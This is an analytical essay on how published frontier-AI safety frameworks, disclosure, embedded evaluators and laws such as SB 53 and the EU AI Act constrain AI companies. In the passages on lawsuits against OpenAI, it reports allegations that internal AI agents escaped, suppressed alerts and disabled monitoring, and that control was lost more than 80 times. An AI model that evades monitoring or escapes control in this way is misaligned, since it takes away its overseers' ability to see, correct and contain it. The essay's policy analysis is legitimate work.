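Version 3 already has a floor of this kind in the ASL-3 protections, with the Roadmap's goals above it. But a floor becomes outdated over time. This one covers chemical and biological weapons but not hacking, which caused most of the alarm in 2026. A company could raise the floor by adding each new safeguard after running it successfully for, say, a year. That would also help lawmakers, because Karnofsky has found that they are much more willing to require what companies already do. Companies may attempt less, however, if every success becomes permanent. Letting them replace a safeguard with one that outsiders agree is at least as strong would reduce that risk.

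Requiring advance notice addresses the problem of companies changing rules just before a launch. Anthropic narrowed its security standard on 14 May 2025 and released Claude Opus 4 later that month. If it had promised 90 days' notice of any weakening and given that notice on 14 May, the new wording would have taken effect on 12 August. Anthropic would therefore have had to meet the old standard, delay the model, or openly break its promise.

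Notice would have been practical for version 3 as well. According to Thomas, many employees had been able to see near-final drafts for at least three months. Karnofsky considered the change urgent because the old rules were distorting Anthropic's work every day, and waiting longer would have prolonged that. But he had already been pushing for the change for about a year. Even with notice, a patient company could still weaken its rules well ahead of a launch, but critics would have time to object and employees to decide whether to stay.

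Someone also has to decide what counts as a weakening. When Anthropic revised its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons in 2026, it made one part harder to reach and another easier. The simplest rule would require notice of every change to a threshold or safeguard, unless an outsider confirms that the change only makes it stricter.

Karnofsky says he wants good policies to be hard to change for bad reasons but not for good ones, and requiring outside approval for changes comes closest to this. A company waiting to launch a model is badly placed to judge whether its reasons for a change are good, but an outside body with access to confidential test results could do so. If that body also decided when a model had crossed a threshold, the company would have less opportunity to deny that it had.

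Suitable bodies are scarce, and Anthropic argues that no well-established organizations exist for broad outside review. Williams and Freund reply that committing to work with such organizations would encourage people to create them. Independence is another difficulty. Mowshowitz has little confidence in Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust because of who sits on it and how the company has acted, and he would presumably want an approving body with fewer ties to the company.

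Competition remains the hardest objection, because a company can leave any voluntary arrangement when a rival pulls ahead. A body that served several companies would have some advantage here, because it could check whether rivals had actually dropped a safeguard before letting one company do the same, and it could make its approval expire once the rivals restored theirs.

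## Whether publication and outside scrutiny change company behaviour

A company that promises only to publish its safety policy and test results may still behave better because other people read them. For that to happen, the company has to publish them, outsiders have to notice a lapse or a weakened rule, someone with influence over the company has to react, and the company has to change its behaviour in response.

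Suppose outsiders notice 80% of a company's lapses, someone with influence over the company reacts to half of those, and the company corrects half of the lapses that draw a reaction. Scrutiny then corrects 20% of all lapses. If outsiders noticed every lapse, that would rise only to 25%. More disclosure may therefore do less than its supporters hope, unless the reaction also gets stronger.

Counting corrected lapses misses the lapses that companies avoid because they expect public criticism. Nobody can see those by watching one company, but they should show up in a comparison of many. Researchers have made that comparison for thousands of American factories that release toxic chemicals.

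### State laws that made factories plan

In the 1990s, fourteen American states passed laws requiring factories to plan how they would reduce toxic pollution. Under these management-based rules, each plant set its own goals and procedures, much as an AI company does in its safety framework. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, compared just over 31,000 plants, some covered by these laws and some elsewhere.

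Bennear measured results with the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database of the releases that large factories must report each year. *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure*, the research project's final report by Stavins and Miller, states that plants under the planning laws cut their releases by 30% more than other plants and were more likely to prevent pollution at its source. The comparison accounted for differences in the plants, their owners, other regulations and state residents' environmental views.

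Publicity may explain only part of this. Managers could have found overlooked savings while planning, and they would have made those savings without outside scrutiny. But the plants also had to file public progress reports, which made it easier to compare plants. The states required planning and reporting together, so the 30% can't be divided between the two.

The same project also looked at disclosure without planning. Chlorine manufacturers could replace their older mercury or diaphragm cells with cleaner membrane cells. Using records from 1976 to 2001, the researchers found that plants with the older cells were no more likely to switch technology or shut down if they had to report to the federal inventory. New cells are a big investment, and the prospect of bad publicity was apparently not enough to make manufacturers buy them.

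### The chemical industry's voluntary code

Responsible Care, a programme the American chemical industry launched in October 1989, is a closer match for the AI pledges. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14%, partly because of the accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands. The Chemical Manufacturers Association required its members to adopt ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices.

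King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that the codes set standards for firms' actions but not for their results. One code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without saying how much, so a firm could comply by using less paper in its offices. Members assessed their own progress each year and sent the result, signed by the chief executive, to the association. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

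King and Lenox followed 3,606 factories, belonging to about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They estimated how much a factory of a given size and type would normally release, and scored each factory by how far its releases were above or below that level.

Members improved no faster than non-members. In the simplest comparisons they improved more slowly, but that difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between firms. They are therefore more confident that the programme did no good than that it did harm. Members had also started out dirtier than non-members, so they should have had more easy improvements to make.

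The industry as a whole did much better. Its toxicity-weighted releases fell by nearly half over the period, and they fell faster after 1990, though not among the members. One possible explanation is that membership acted as a "smoke screen". Outsiders couldn't tell firms that had worked hard from those that had merely signed, so critics may have concentrated on firms that hadn't signed. AI pledges could have a similar effect, because signatures are much easier to count than safeguards.

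### Why the laws worked better than the code

Anyone could look up a factory's releases in the federal inventory, both for factories under a state planning law and for those in Responsible Care, so public data does not explain the difference between the two groups.

Compulsion seems the most likely explanation. The laws applied to factories whether or not their owners wanted to improve, while firms chose to join the trade association, and dirtier firms had more to gain from its good reputation. Factories under the laws also filed public progress reports, whereas Responsible Care members reported to their own association. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) add some support. They studied the 33/50 Program, in which the federal government asked firms to cut certain toxic releases voluntarily, and found no link between joining and lower releases.

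The two main studies also measured different things, which may explain some of the gap between their results. Bennear counted pounds of chemicals, so a factory that greatly reduced its use of a mild chemical but not a deadly one would have looked like a success. King and Lenox would have scored the same factory poorly.

Voluntary AI pledges have more in common with Responsible Care than with the state laws. They mostly set procedures, the companies assess themselves, and breaking them carries no penalty. One advantage of the pledges over Responsible Care is that companies publish their frameworks and test reports.

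Responsible Care later changed. In Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative responded to the study by pointing out that a new management system had replaced the old codes, and that members now had to follow a security programme with third-party verification. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King wrote that, according to a federal government report, the study had played a direct role in improving Responsible Care.

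If so, outside scrutiny worked, although it took more than a decade. But King and Lenox had noted before their article appeared that the programme was already moving towards third-party verification, so the study may only have sped up that change.

### The missing report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released its AI model Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which it normally describes a model's safety tests. Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that Google appeared to have broken its 2023 promise to the White House to publish reports on major new models.

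Google explained that the release was "experimental". Tulsee Doshi, who led the Gemini product, said the company had already run the safety tests and would publish a card when the model went into full production. But TIME pointed out that Google had by then opened the model to all its hundreds of millions of free users.

Google published a short model card 22 days after the release. On 28 April it added 17 pages about specific tests, which had found "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas such as hacking. The campaign group PauseAI (2025) called a protest outside Google DeepMind's London headquarters for 30 June. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), an open letter to Google DeepMind's chief executive published on 29 August, lists 63 parliamentarians as signatories. They accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments and called the release "a troubling breach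 of trust".

The delay is hard to call a breach of the Seoul commitments, because the text sets no deadline for companies to publish their results. The letter's argument is stronger under paragraph VIII, the promise to explain what part outsiders play in testing. When journalists asked Google whether the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had tested the model, Google refused to confirm it. In August a spokesperson told TIME that Google had shared the model with the institute and with other testers, including Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. The institute had received it only after the release.

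Outsiders noticed a missing document after about two weeks, but took five months to learn that the government's testers did not get the model before its public release. The late access probably matters more for safety than the late paperwork, but nobody could have learned about the late access from Google's website.

Google got some bad press over the affair. It denied breaking any commitment, and nothing in the coverage suggests that it lost customers. The parliamentarians could have threatened it with legislation, but the government was in no hurry to legislate. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary at the time, had said during the 2024 election campaign that he would "require" leading companies to share their safety tests. By February 2025 the government had reportedly delayed its plans to regulate AI.

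Critics also have to choose their targets. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that OpenAI was 22 days late with the safety report for its Deep Research tool, and that Meta's model card for Llama 4 was about as thin as Google's. PauseAI UK's director, Joseph Miller, told TIME that the group had concentrated on Google because DeepMind was nearby, so a company based elsewhere could have done the same thing and received much less criticism.

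### What Google did afterwards

The letter demanded that Google count a model as deployed once the public can use it, publish a timeline for its safety reports, and state who tests each model and when. In its reply to the press, Google agreed to none of these demands.

Google's next major release still went better. The safety report for Gemini 3 was available on launch day in November 2025, when The Stack's *Google releases Gemini 3, launches Antigravity platform* linked to it. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) states that independent groups had tested a similar earlier version, and that their findings informed the decision on whether the model had reached a dangerous level. The report disclosed some mildly unflattering findings, including that outside testers rated the model's potential for radiological and nuclear misuse as "moderate", the second of four grades.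 But its overview of this testing did not name the groups, although the parliamentarians had specifically asked for the names.

It is hard to know how much of the improvement came from the criticism. European Union rules for general-purpose models had begun to apply that August, and may have prompted some of it, since Google's report refers to "systemic risk", a term those rules use. Google may also simply have wanted to avoid another month of questions, in which case the criticism did have an effect.

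The improvement was also uneven. *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* called the model card for a later release "thin". Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) was far longer, at more than 30 pages, with separate sections on independent testing. Dragan and Popa (2026) presented Google's approach to that model's safety on 13 October in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*.

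### The reaction to Anthropic's new policy

Anthropic announced its decision to drop its pause commitment in February 2026, so readers did not have to find that change themselves. They are less reliable at catching small changes. The original escape clause applied only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic widened the clause in the second version of the policy to cover competitors that were less careful, but Williams and Freund found that many people still thought the pause was binding. They also noticed that the 2026 version no longer covered radiological and nuclear risks or mentioned cyber operations, and that it gave no reason for these changes.

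The February change was still drawing criticism nine months later. On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organization, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the organizers cited the dropped pause commitment, and the statement accused the company of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about. The signatories included Judea Pearl, Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark. The center's newsletter, *AISN #86*, reported more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

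Investors have much more power over Anthropic than the petition's signatories do, and they seemed untroubled. The shares rose sharply on the day Anthropic disclosed its training delay. Basu reported that Anthropic had already warned investors in its prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", while laying out a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion. The petition repeats part of that prospectus, so it is unlikely to frighten shareholders.

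Recruits may have more influence. Amodei writes that many people have joined Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was why. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Amodei has an interest in making this claim, but it is plausible because AI companies compete hard for a small number of researchers. If a safety promise attracted staff, dropping it should also put some off, though Anthropic has published nothing that would show whether it did.

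Anthropic has not restored its general pause commitment, but some of its later decisions match what critics had asked for. Williams and Freund complained that few Risk Reports would need independent review, and version 3.2 of the policy made such reviews easier to require. Anthropic brought in embedded evaluators in October and disclosed a pause in new releases in November.

It is hard to credit the November statement with much of this, since the evaluators arrived a month earlier. Amodei presents bringing them in as one step in his plan for pacing AI development. Earlier criticism may have made such steps more attractive, but critics mostly got more openness and some voluntary restraint, and did not regain the promise they had objected to losing.

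### Evaluators who work inside the companies

Embedded evaluators are outsiders with regular access to a company's internal work. Anthropic described its arrangement in *An update on independent evaluators* in October 2026, and OpenAI described its own in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* the following month.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six staff of METR | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
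| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each organization |
| Right to publish | Anthropic cannot veto their reports | They publish independently |
| Company's rights | Can require narrow redactions | Can redact confidential information and request delays |

Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

These arrangements mainly make problems easier to notice. During the Gemini affair, outsiders could see that a document was missing, but they couldn't see that the government's testers were still waiting for the model. Someone working inside Google might have known this before the launch. An embedded evaluator could also find out that managers had ignored a warning, or that staff were reading a rule more loosely than the public would.

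King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation may need penalties imposed by "informed outsiders", people who know enough to judge a company's conduct and are independent enough to do so fairly. Most critics of AI companies have been independent but poorly informed. Embedded evaluators know much more, but the company controls their access, which puts their independence at some risk. Anthropic made its commitment voluntarily and can presumably end it. An evaluator who expects to lose access after a harsh report may write a gentler one.

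The right to redact matters most when the redacted material supports the main conclusion. METR's November review of Anthropic's research threshold gave readers a much more precise picture of how close the models were to it. But because Anthropic had withheld the forecasts, readers couldn't fully check the company's reasoning when it announced that it had met the threshold.

Delaying a report can do more damage than redacting it. Even an accurate report on a broken safeguard can't affect the release if it comes out after the launch. OpenAI can only request a delay, so the damage depends largely on how often evaluators agree. The scope of an assessment also matters, because an organization that has agreed to study one system may never see a problem in another.

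Anthropic compares its evaluators to examiners who work full time inside a bank. Those examiners represent a regulator that can order the bank to change its conduct, but METR's staff can publish their findings and must rely on others to act on them.

Better checking may also make a company look worse at first. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* argues that closer monitoring can raise or lower the pollution that firms report, depending on how well regulators can verify the figures. If Anthropic and OpenAI start disclosing more failures than their rivals, the most likely reason may be that someone is now checking for them.

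### What companies leave out

The most serious objection to relying on publicity is that companies choose what to publish and have an incentive to leave out the worst parts. Vidovic and Khanna cite research by Kim and Lyon that found this sort of bias in firms' voluntary reports of greenhouse gas cuts to the American government. Vidovic and Khanna therefore used compulsory pollution reports for their own study.

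Compulsory reports have gaps too. A factory does not have to report a chemical if it uses less than a set amount. Stavins and Miller describe a factory that releases 500 pounds each of two chemicals in one year. The next year it reports 495 pounds of the first and nothing for the second, because its use of the second has dropped below the threshold. Its reported total falls by about half, from 1,000 pounds to 495. If it is still releasing 500 pounds of the second chemical, its true total has fallen only to 995.

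In Massachusetts, up to 40% of the reported decline in toxic releases may have come from such gaps. Ignoring the gaps could also put a factory in the wrong quarter of the rankings 45% of the time. Bennear's study used the same federal inventory, so the gaps could also explain part of the 30% improvement.

AI companies have found similar ways to avoid reporting. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 on the grounds that it was "not a frontier model", as Nolan reported, and Google called Gemini 2.5 Pro experimental. The two companies only had to describe their models differently, whereas factories in Massachusetts had to reduce their use of a chemical to get below a threshold set by the state.

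A company can also publish an accurate result that is hard to interpret. Google's framework uses alerts to warn that a model may be nearing a dangerous level of capability. Its Gemini 3 Pro report disclosed that an earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, had set off the alert for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Gemini 3 Pro did not set it off, but by then Google had revised its framework and its method of assessment. Google considers the new method better matched to real harm, and it kept the extra protections as a precaution. But readers of the report can't tell whether Gemini 3 Pro would have set off the old alert.

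Selective disclosure still has some value. Google's disclosure about the alert gave critics a specific question to ask that they wouldn't otherwise have had. Outsiders can also test a released model themselves, regardless of what the company discloses in its model card. But they depend almost entirely on what the company and its embedded evaluators publish about security and about models used only internally.

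King and Lenox could test the chemical industry's claims because the law required every large factory to report the same figures in the same form, whether or not it had joined Responsible Care. They warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many other industries. No comparable set of figures exists for frontier AI. A short standard list would be a start. It could include the dates on which outside testers received each model, the number of successful attacks on its safeguards, and any safety test the company had planned but not run. Companies could still give misleading answers, but omissions would be much easier to notice on a standard form than in a report whose contents each company chooses.

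## How routine, imitation and law hold companies to published frameworks

A published framework may constrain a company even when no critic is watching. Employees get used to following it, other companies copy it, and lawmakers write parts of it into statutes. All three can make the framework harder to abandon. Political scientists call this path dependence, the tendency of earlier choices to make some later choices easier and others harder.

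### Why early choices become hard to reverse

Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, prefers to define "path dependence" narrowly, as a process in which each step along a path makes it harder to switch to an alternative and so makes another step in the same direction more likely. People sometimes use the term more broadly to mean only that history matters.

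He illustrates this with an urn that holds one red ball and one black ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random, puts it back, and adds another of the same colour. The chance of drawing red starts at 1 in 2. If the first ball is red, the chance rises to 2 in 3, and after a second red it is 3 in 4. Once the urn holds 1,000 balls, adding one more changes the chance by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The mix eventually settles somewhere between nearly all red and nearly all black, and the early draws largely determine where.

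Pierson takes from the economist Brian Arthur four conditions under which technologies behave like this:

- They cost a lot to set up, so people who have paid once would rather not pay again for something else.
- People get better at using them with practice.
- They become more useful as others adopt them, as cars did once there were roads and repair shops.
- People back the option they expect to win, which helps it win.

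Another economist, Douglass North, argued that institutions meet the same conditions, and that one institution encourages others that depend on it.

Safety frameworks fit this description reasonably well. A company has to find people to write the framework and run the tests, and those people improve with practice. Auditors and testers can reuse their methods if several companies have similar frameworks. A company that expects governments to require a framework also has a reason to write one early.

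But the theory predicts only that an early choice will last, whether it is good or poor. Pierson discusses two critics, Liebowitz and Margolis, who think lasting mistakes are rare in markets because investors can profit by backing the better option. He replies that this hardly applies to institutions, since nobody can patent a better one or raise venture capital for it. A company that designs a better safety framework has the same problem, because it pays for the work and its rivals can copy the result for free.

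### Posts, review steps and reporting routes

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, created the post of Responsible Scaling Officer and committed the company to updating the policy regularly. The officer still oversees compliance under the 2026 rewrite. Williams and Freund note that staff can also report possible violations anonymously.

A post like this makes it harder to ignore the framework quietly. A manager who wants to skip a test has to persuade the officer or go around them, and either way someone else in the company knows. The officer also has a professional interest in keeping the policy in force. However, an officer can only enforce the current text, so if the company weakens a rule, the officer's job is to check that staff follow the weaker version.

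Few frameworks describe a dedicated executive risk officer. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic 75% for having one, G42, Cohere and Microsoft 25% each for mentioning something similar, and the other eight companies zero. Some of those eight may have an officer whom their framework doesn't mention, and OpenAI has an internal advisory group that does part of the job. Still, most companies have not publicly committed to keeping anyone in this role.

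California law now requires some of these internal routes. Under Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), large developers must offer staff an anonymous way to report concerns, give monthly status updates, and brief officers and directors every quarter, according to the bill tracker PolicyRisk. The law also forbids retaliation against employees who report safety concerns. Even if a company weakened every safeguard in its framework, it would still have to keep these channels open, so its staff would have a protected way to object.

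### Copying among companies

Eleven companies published frameworks after Anthropic, and Williams and Freund write that many modelled theirs on Anthropic's. This is some evidence of imitation, but most of the eleven published around the Seoul deadline, and then the number of frameworks stopped growing. If each new framework had made the next much more likely, a few of the remaining signatories would probably have published one too. Government pressure seems to explain most of the timing, while imitation better explains why the documents are so similar.

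Companies can also imitate a competitor that weakens its commitments. In March 2026, Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use Anthropic's new policy as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, especially on pausing, without adding the reports and public goals that Anthropic had introduced in exchange.

Between April and August, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI each adopted or announced rules that seemed stricter in some respects. But the Future of Life Institute's July index listed all three, along with Anthropic, as having weakened or voided promises to pause.

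It is hard to attribute much of this loosening to Anthropic's example. The clause that counted against OpenAI dates from April 2025, ten months before Anthropic's rewrite, and xAI and Google DeepMind had both loosened parts of their frameworks by September 2025. Any later loosening could be imitation or a response to the same competition that Anthropic cited. To tell which, one would need to know whether the company still intended to keep its pause promise when Anthropic gave up its own.

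### What three laws require of a framework

Frameworks began as a voluntary practice, but according to Williams and Freund, they then served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. This is the kind of web North had in mind, because a company that wanted to give up frameworks altogether would now have to get the law changed in several places.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025), large developers must write, publish, implement and comply with a framework. The duty to comply is the main change, because a company that ignored a voluntary framework risked little more than criticism.

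The framework must explain how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, protects its systems and governs itself. In the definition that Latham & Watkins reproduce, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve certain kinds of behaviour, such as a model carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or giving expert-level help with a weapon.

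The company can be fined if it fails to publish a required document, makes a false statement about risk or doesn't comply with its own framework, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider (2025). The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. Stelling and colleagues point out that what counts as a single violation is still legally unclear. For example, if a company promises outside testing and skips it for three models, a court might find one violation or three.

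Legislators softened the bill before passing it. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million and removed assessments of internally used models from the public disclosure requirements, according to a bill analysis from the California Legislature. Companies now send summaries of those assessments confidentially to the state's Office of Emergency Services. There is also an exemption for false statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances, according to another analysis from the California State Assembly.

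New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, with agreed amendments that brought it close to California's law. In Europe, the AI Act imposes legal duties, and companies can show they meet them by signing a code of practice with a chapter on safety and security.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | European Union, AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content of the framework | How the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, with thresholds it chooses | Close to California's | Measurable risk tiers, safeguards and responsibilities |
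| Revision | Yearly review; publish material changes and the reasons within 30 days | Close to California's | Yearly assessment; send each update and a changelog to the EU's AI Office |
| Violation | Missing documents, false statements, or breaking one's own framework | Missing reports or false statements | Failing to meet the AI Act's duties on systemic risk |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
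| Position in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Due to take effect in January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |

A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million in Europe, whereas in California it would have to commit hundreds of separate violations to owe a comparable sum.

The more important difference is that the AI Act requires companies to assess and mitigate systemic risks whatever their frameworks contain, so the AI Office can object that a framework is too weak. SB 53 sets no comparable minimum level of safety and mainly holds a company to the framework it wrote.

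Fining companies for breaking their published frameworks gives them a reason to promise less. Suppose one company promises to have outsiders test every model and misses one, while another promises outside tests "as appropriate" and never arranges any. The first company has broken its framework, and the second probably hasn't. A fine of $1 million is small for such companies, but their lawyers will still prefer the wording that can't lead to a lawsuit.

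SB 53 makes some secrecy harder. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), large developers must send the state an assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. Williams and Freund think the contents of Anthropic's Risk Reports broadly match what California and the European Union expect. Rivals that would never have copied the Risk Reports may therefore have to write something similar, although the public won't necessarily see it.

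### Separate documents for legal compliance

Anthropic has published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy these laws instead of relying on its Responsible Scaling Policy, as Williams and Freund mention in a footnote. OpenAI likewise wrote its Frontier Governance Framework for regulators and kept its Preparedness Framework alongside it.

A company with two documents can keep the legally enforceable one modest and put its more ambitious promises in the other. If only the compliance document counts as the framework under SB 53, Anthropic can break or rewrite a promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy without violating the duty to comply with its framework. The law's rule against false statements would still apply to what Anthropic tells the public about catastrophic risk.

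There is a reasonable case for not letting the attorney general enforce voluntary goals. A company fined for every missed goal would probably publish fewer of them, and Anthropic's public targets might not exist if they were enforceable. But this also means that SB 53 may do little to enforce the promises critics care about most. Less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its pause commitment by editing the voluntary document.

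A court could still decide that a voluntary policy is part of a company's framework, particularly if the company uses it to make release decisions. SB 53 requires a company to implement what it publishes, and it would be strange if the document staff actually followed had no legal weight.

### The Midas Project's allegation about a coding model

An early dispute under SB 53 concerned a few words in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. The *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* said this was the first launch OpenAI was treating as High capability in cybersecurity, "activating the associated safeguards". OpenAI did this as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold.

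The framework calls for special safeguards at that level to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project, the watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without them and so had broken California's law. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but called its own wording "ambiguous", according to Fortune (2026). On OpenAI's reading, a model needs these safeguards only if it combines high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, roughly the ability to pursue a goal for a long time without supervision. OpenAI had explained this in the model's safety report.

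OpenAI's reading has some logic, because a model that can't act alone for long has less opportunity to do damage. But in the system card OpenAI also advertises GPT-5.3-Codex as able to take on "long-running tasks that involve research, tool use, and complex execution". Long tasks aren't the same as autonomy, and OpenAI adds that users can steer the model while it works. Still, the framework leaves it to OpenAI to draw the line between the two.

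OpenAI clarified its rule in the safety report for the model in question, so it settled the rule's meaning just when it needed the answer. If it had edited the framework instead, SB 53 would probably have required it to publish the change with a justification. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* lists the case under "Evading the rules" and criticizes companies for writing the standards by which others grade them.

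OpenAI's admission of ambiguity could help it by making an honest misreading more plausible, since the good-faith exemption protects honest and reasonable statements about compliance. But the exemption doesn't cover conduct, which was the Midas Project's main complaint. The admission could also hurt OpenAI. In contract disputes, courts often read an unclear clause against the party that wrote it. If they did the same with safety frameworks, vague wording, which now mostly protects companies, would become a legal risk for them.

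No court appears to have ruled on the allegation, and the Midas Project can't itself sue for the penalty. In September it made another accusation, about risk assessments that OpenAI had promised to publish. The attorney general has sued OpenAI, but over a different matter.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, both much older than SB 53. Its introduction alleges that OpenAI failed to follow "its own internal policies" but doesn't mention the Preparedness Framework or SB 53. *Vinyas's Shortform*, a summary of the claims by the LessWrong user Vinyas (2026), also lists none under SB 53.

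The case seems to depend more on what OpenAI told the public than on its published framework. Bonta alleges that the company repeatedly assured people that it monitored its models and tested them in secure environments, while it removed protections for experiments and missed signs that its agents had escaped. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from them.

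The older laws have practical advantages for him. To prove a breach of the framework, he might have had to show that an internal test was a "large-scale internal deployment", a term OpenAI never defined. To prove deception, he can compare OpenAI's assurances with what happened. He can also ask for an injunction, which could change OpenAI's conduct more than a fine would. The penalty under the Unfair Competition Law is only $2,500 per violation for each of the two OpenAI entities, so each would have to commit 200 violations for their combined penalties to match a single maximum fine under SB 53. But the total could be far larger if a court counted each misled customer as a separate violation.

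OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the suit appears to single out the company for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the reports and stronger safeguards OpenAI had produced since the attack. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) also reports that Bonta cited one of OpenAI's own disclosures against it. The company had revealed in October that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

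Companies could learn from this to disclose less. But keeping quiet is also risky, because Bonta also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling his investigation. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents. If a court treats that refusal as seriously as the incidents, companies will see disclosure as the safer choice.

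### Liability for public promises and for carelessness

A public promise can create liability even if no statute mentions frameworks. On 1 June 2026, Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The claims include deceptive trade practices, fraudulent misrepresentation and negligence, and PPC Land (2026) reports that the state wants up to $10,000 per violation. The suit is about ChatGPT's effects on its users, and the attorney general alleges that OpenAI falsely assured them ChatGPT was safe.

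Laws against deception give companies a reason to make modest claims. A company that promises an unbreakable filter faces more legal risk than one that promises to "work toward" better filters, even if their filters are identical. These laws can penalize a company for not doing what it says, but the company can comply by changing what it says and leaving its conduct as it is.

Negligence law holds a company to a standard of reasonable care rather than to its own promises. A claimant has to show that the company owed a duty of care, fell short of that standard, and caused harm as a result. A framework could still be useful evidence. If a company wrote that models at a certain level need a particular safeguard, it will struggle to argue later that nobody could have foreseen the danger. Deleting the sentence from the next version of the framework wouldn't help much, because the claimant could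 produce the earlier one.

Imitation also matters, because a company looks careless if it lacks a safeguard that most leading companies use. If they all drop the safeguard, its absence looks more normal, though a court doesn't have to accept an industry's habits as reasonable.

Four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX on 12 November 2026, asking a San Francisco court to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026). The opening of the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies mainly on the companies' own warnings. It cites Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", and Anthropic's statement to investors that insurers might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

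If that argument succeeds, it will create a problem for policies like Anthropic's current one. Karnofsky hoped that a company would be more candid about danger if admitting it did not force a pause. If a court halted development because of such admissions, companies would again be under pressure to deny the danger.

None of these cases is likely to affect the models companies are about to release. Garrett Baker, commenting on Vinyas's summary, doubted that California's suit would move fast enough to matter unless the state sought a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while the case is pending.

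### Whether the form outlasts the content

Path dependence could preserve a framework as a document while its standards fall. Anthropic's 2026 rewrite partly fits this worry, since it kept the officer, the reviews and the regular updates but dropped the general promise to pause.

However, the ASL-3 protections also survived, and they are substantive. Anthropic was already doing everything that survived and had staff to keep it going. No team or routine supported the promise of a large pause for lack of safeguards, so Anthropic could delete it without dismantling anything. Path dependence therefore seems to protect the procedures and safeguards a company already has in place, but to give little protection to promises about what it will do later.

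Even existing safeguards are less secure than this suggests. Suppose a filter cost 30 to build and costs 5 a year to run, and a rival design would cost another 30 to build but only 2 a year to run. The company would need ten years to recover the cost of switching, so it will probably keep the old filter. But it could save 5 a year immediately by turning the filter off. Set-up costs therefore protect a safeguard much better against replacement than against removal. Something else has to deter removal, such as a customer's contract, a regulator or the company's own fear of an accident.

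Procedures can also weaken. Google DeepMind kept a framework throughout but stopped naming the councils in charge, so an employee would have found less guidance in the document on where to raise a concern.

California's law requires large developers to have a framework and review it, and they can be fined for ignoring it. But they can lower the framework's standards as long as they publish the change and a justification. The AI Act does more to protect those standards, but how much more depends on whether the AI Office is willing to reject a weak framework.

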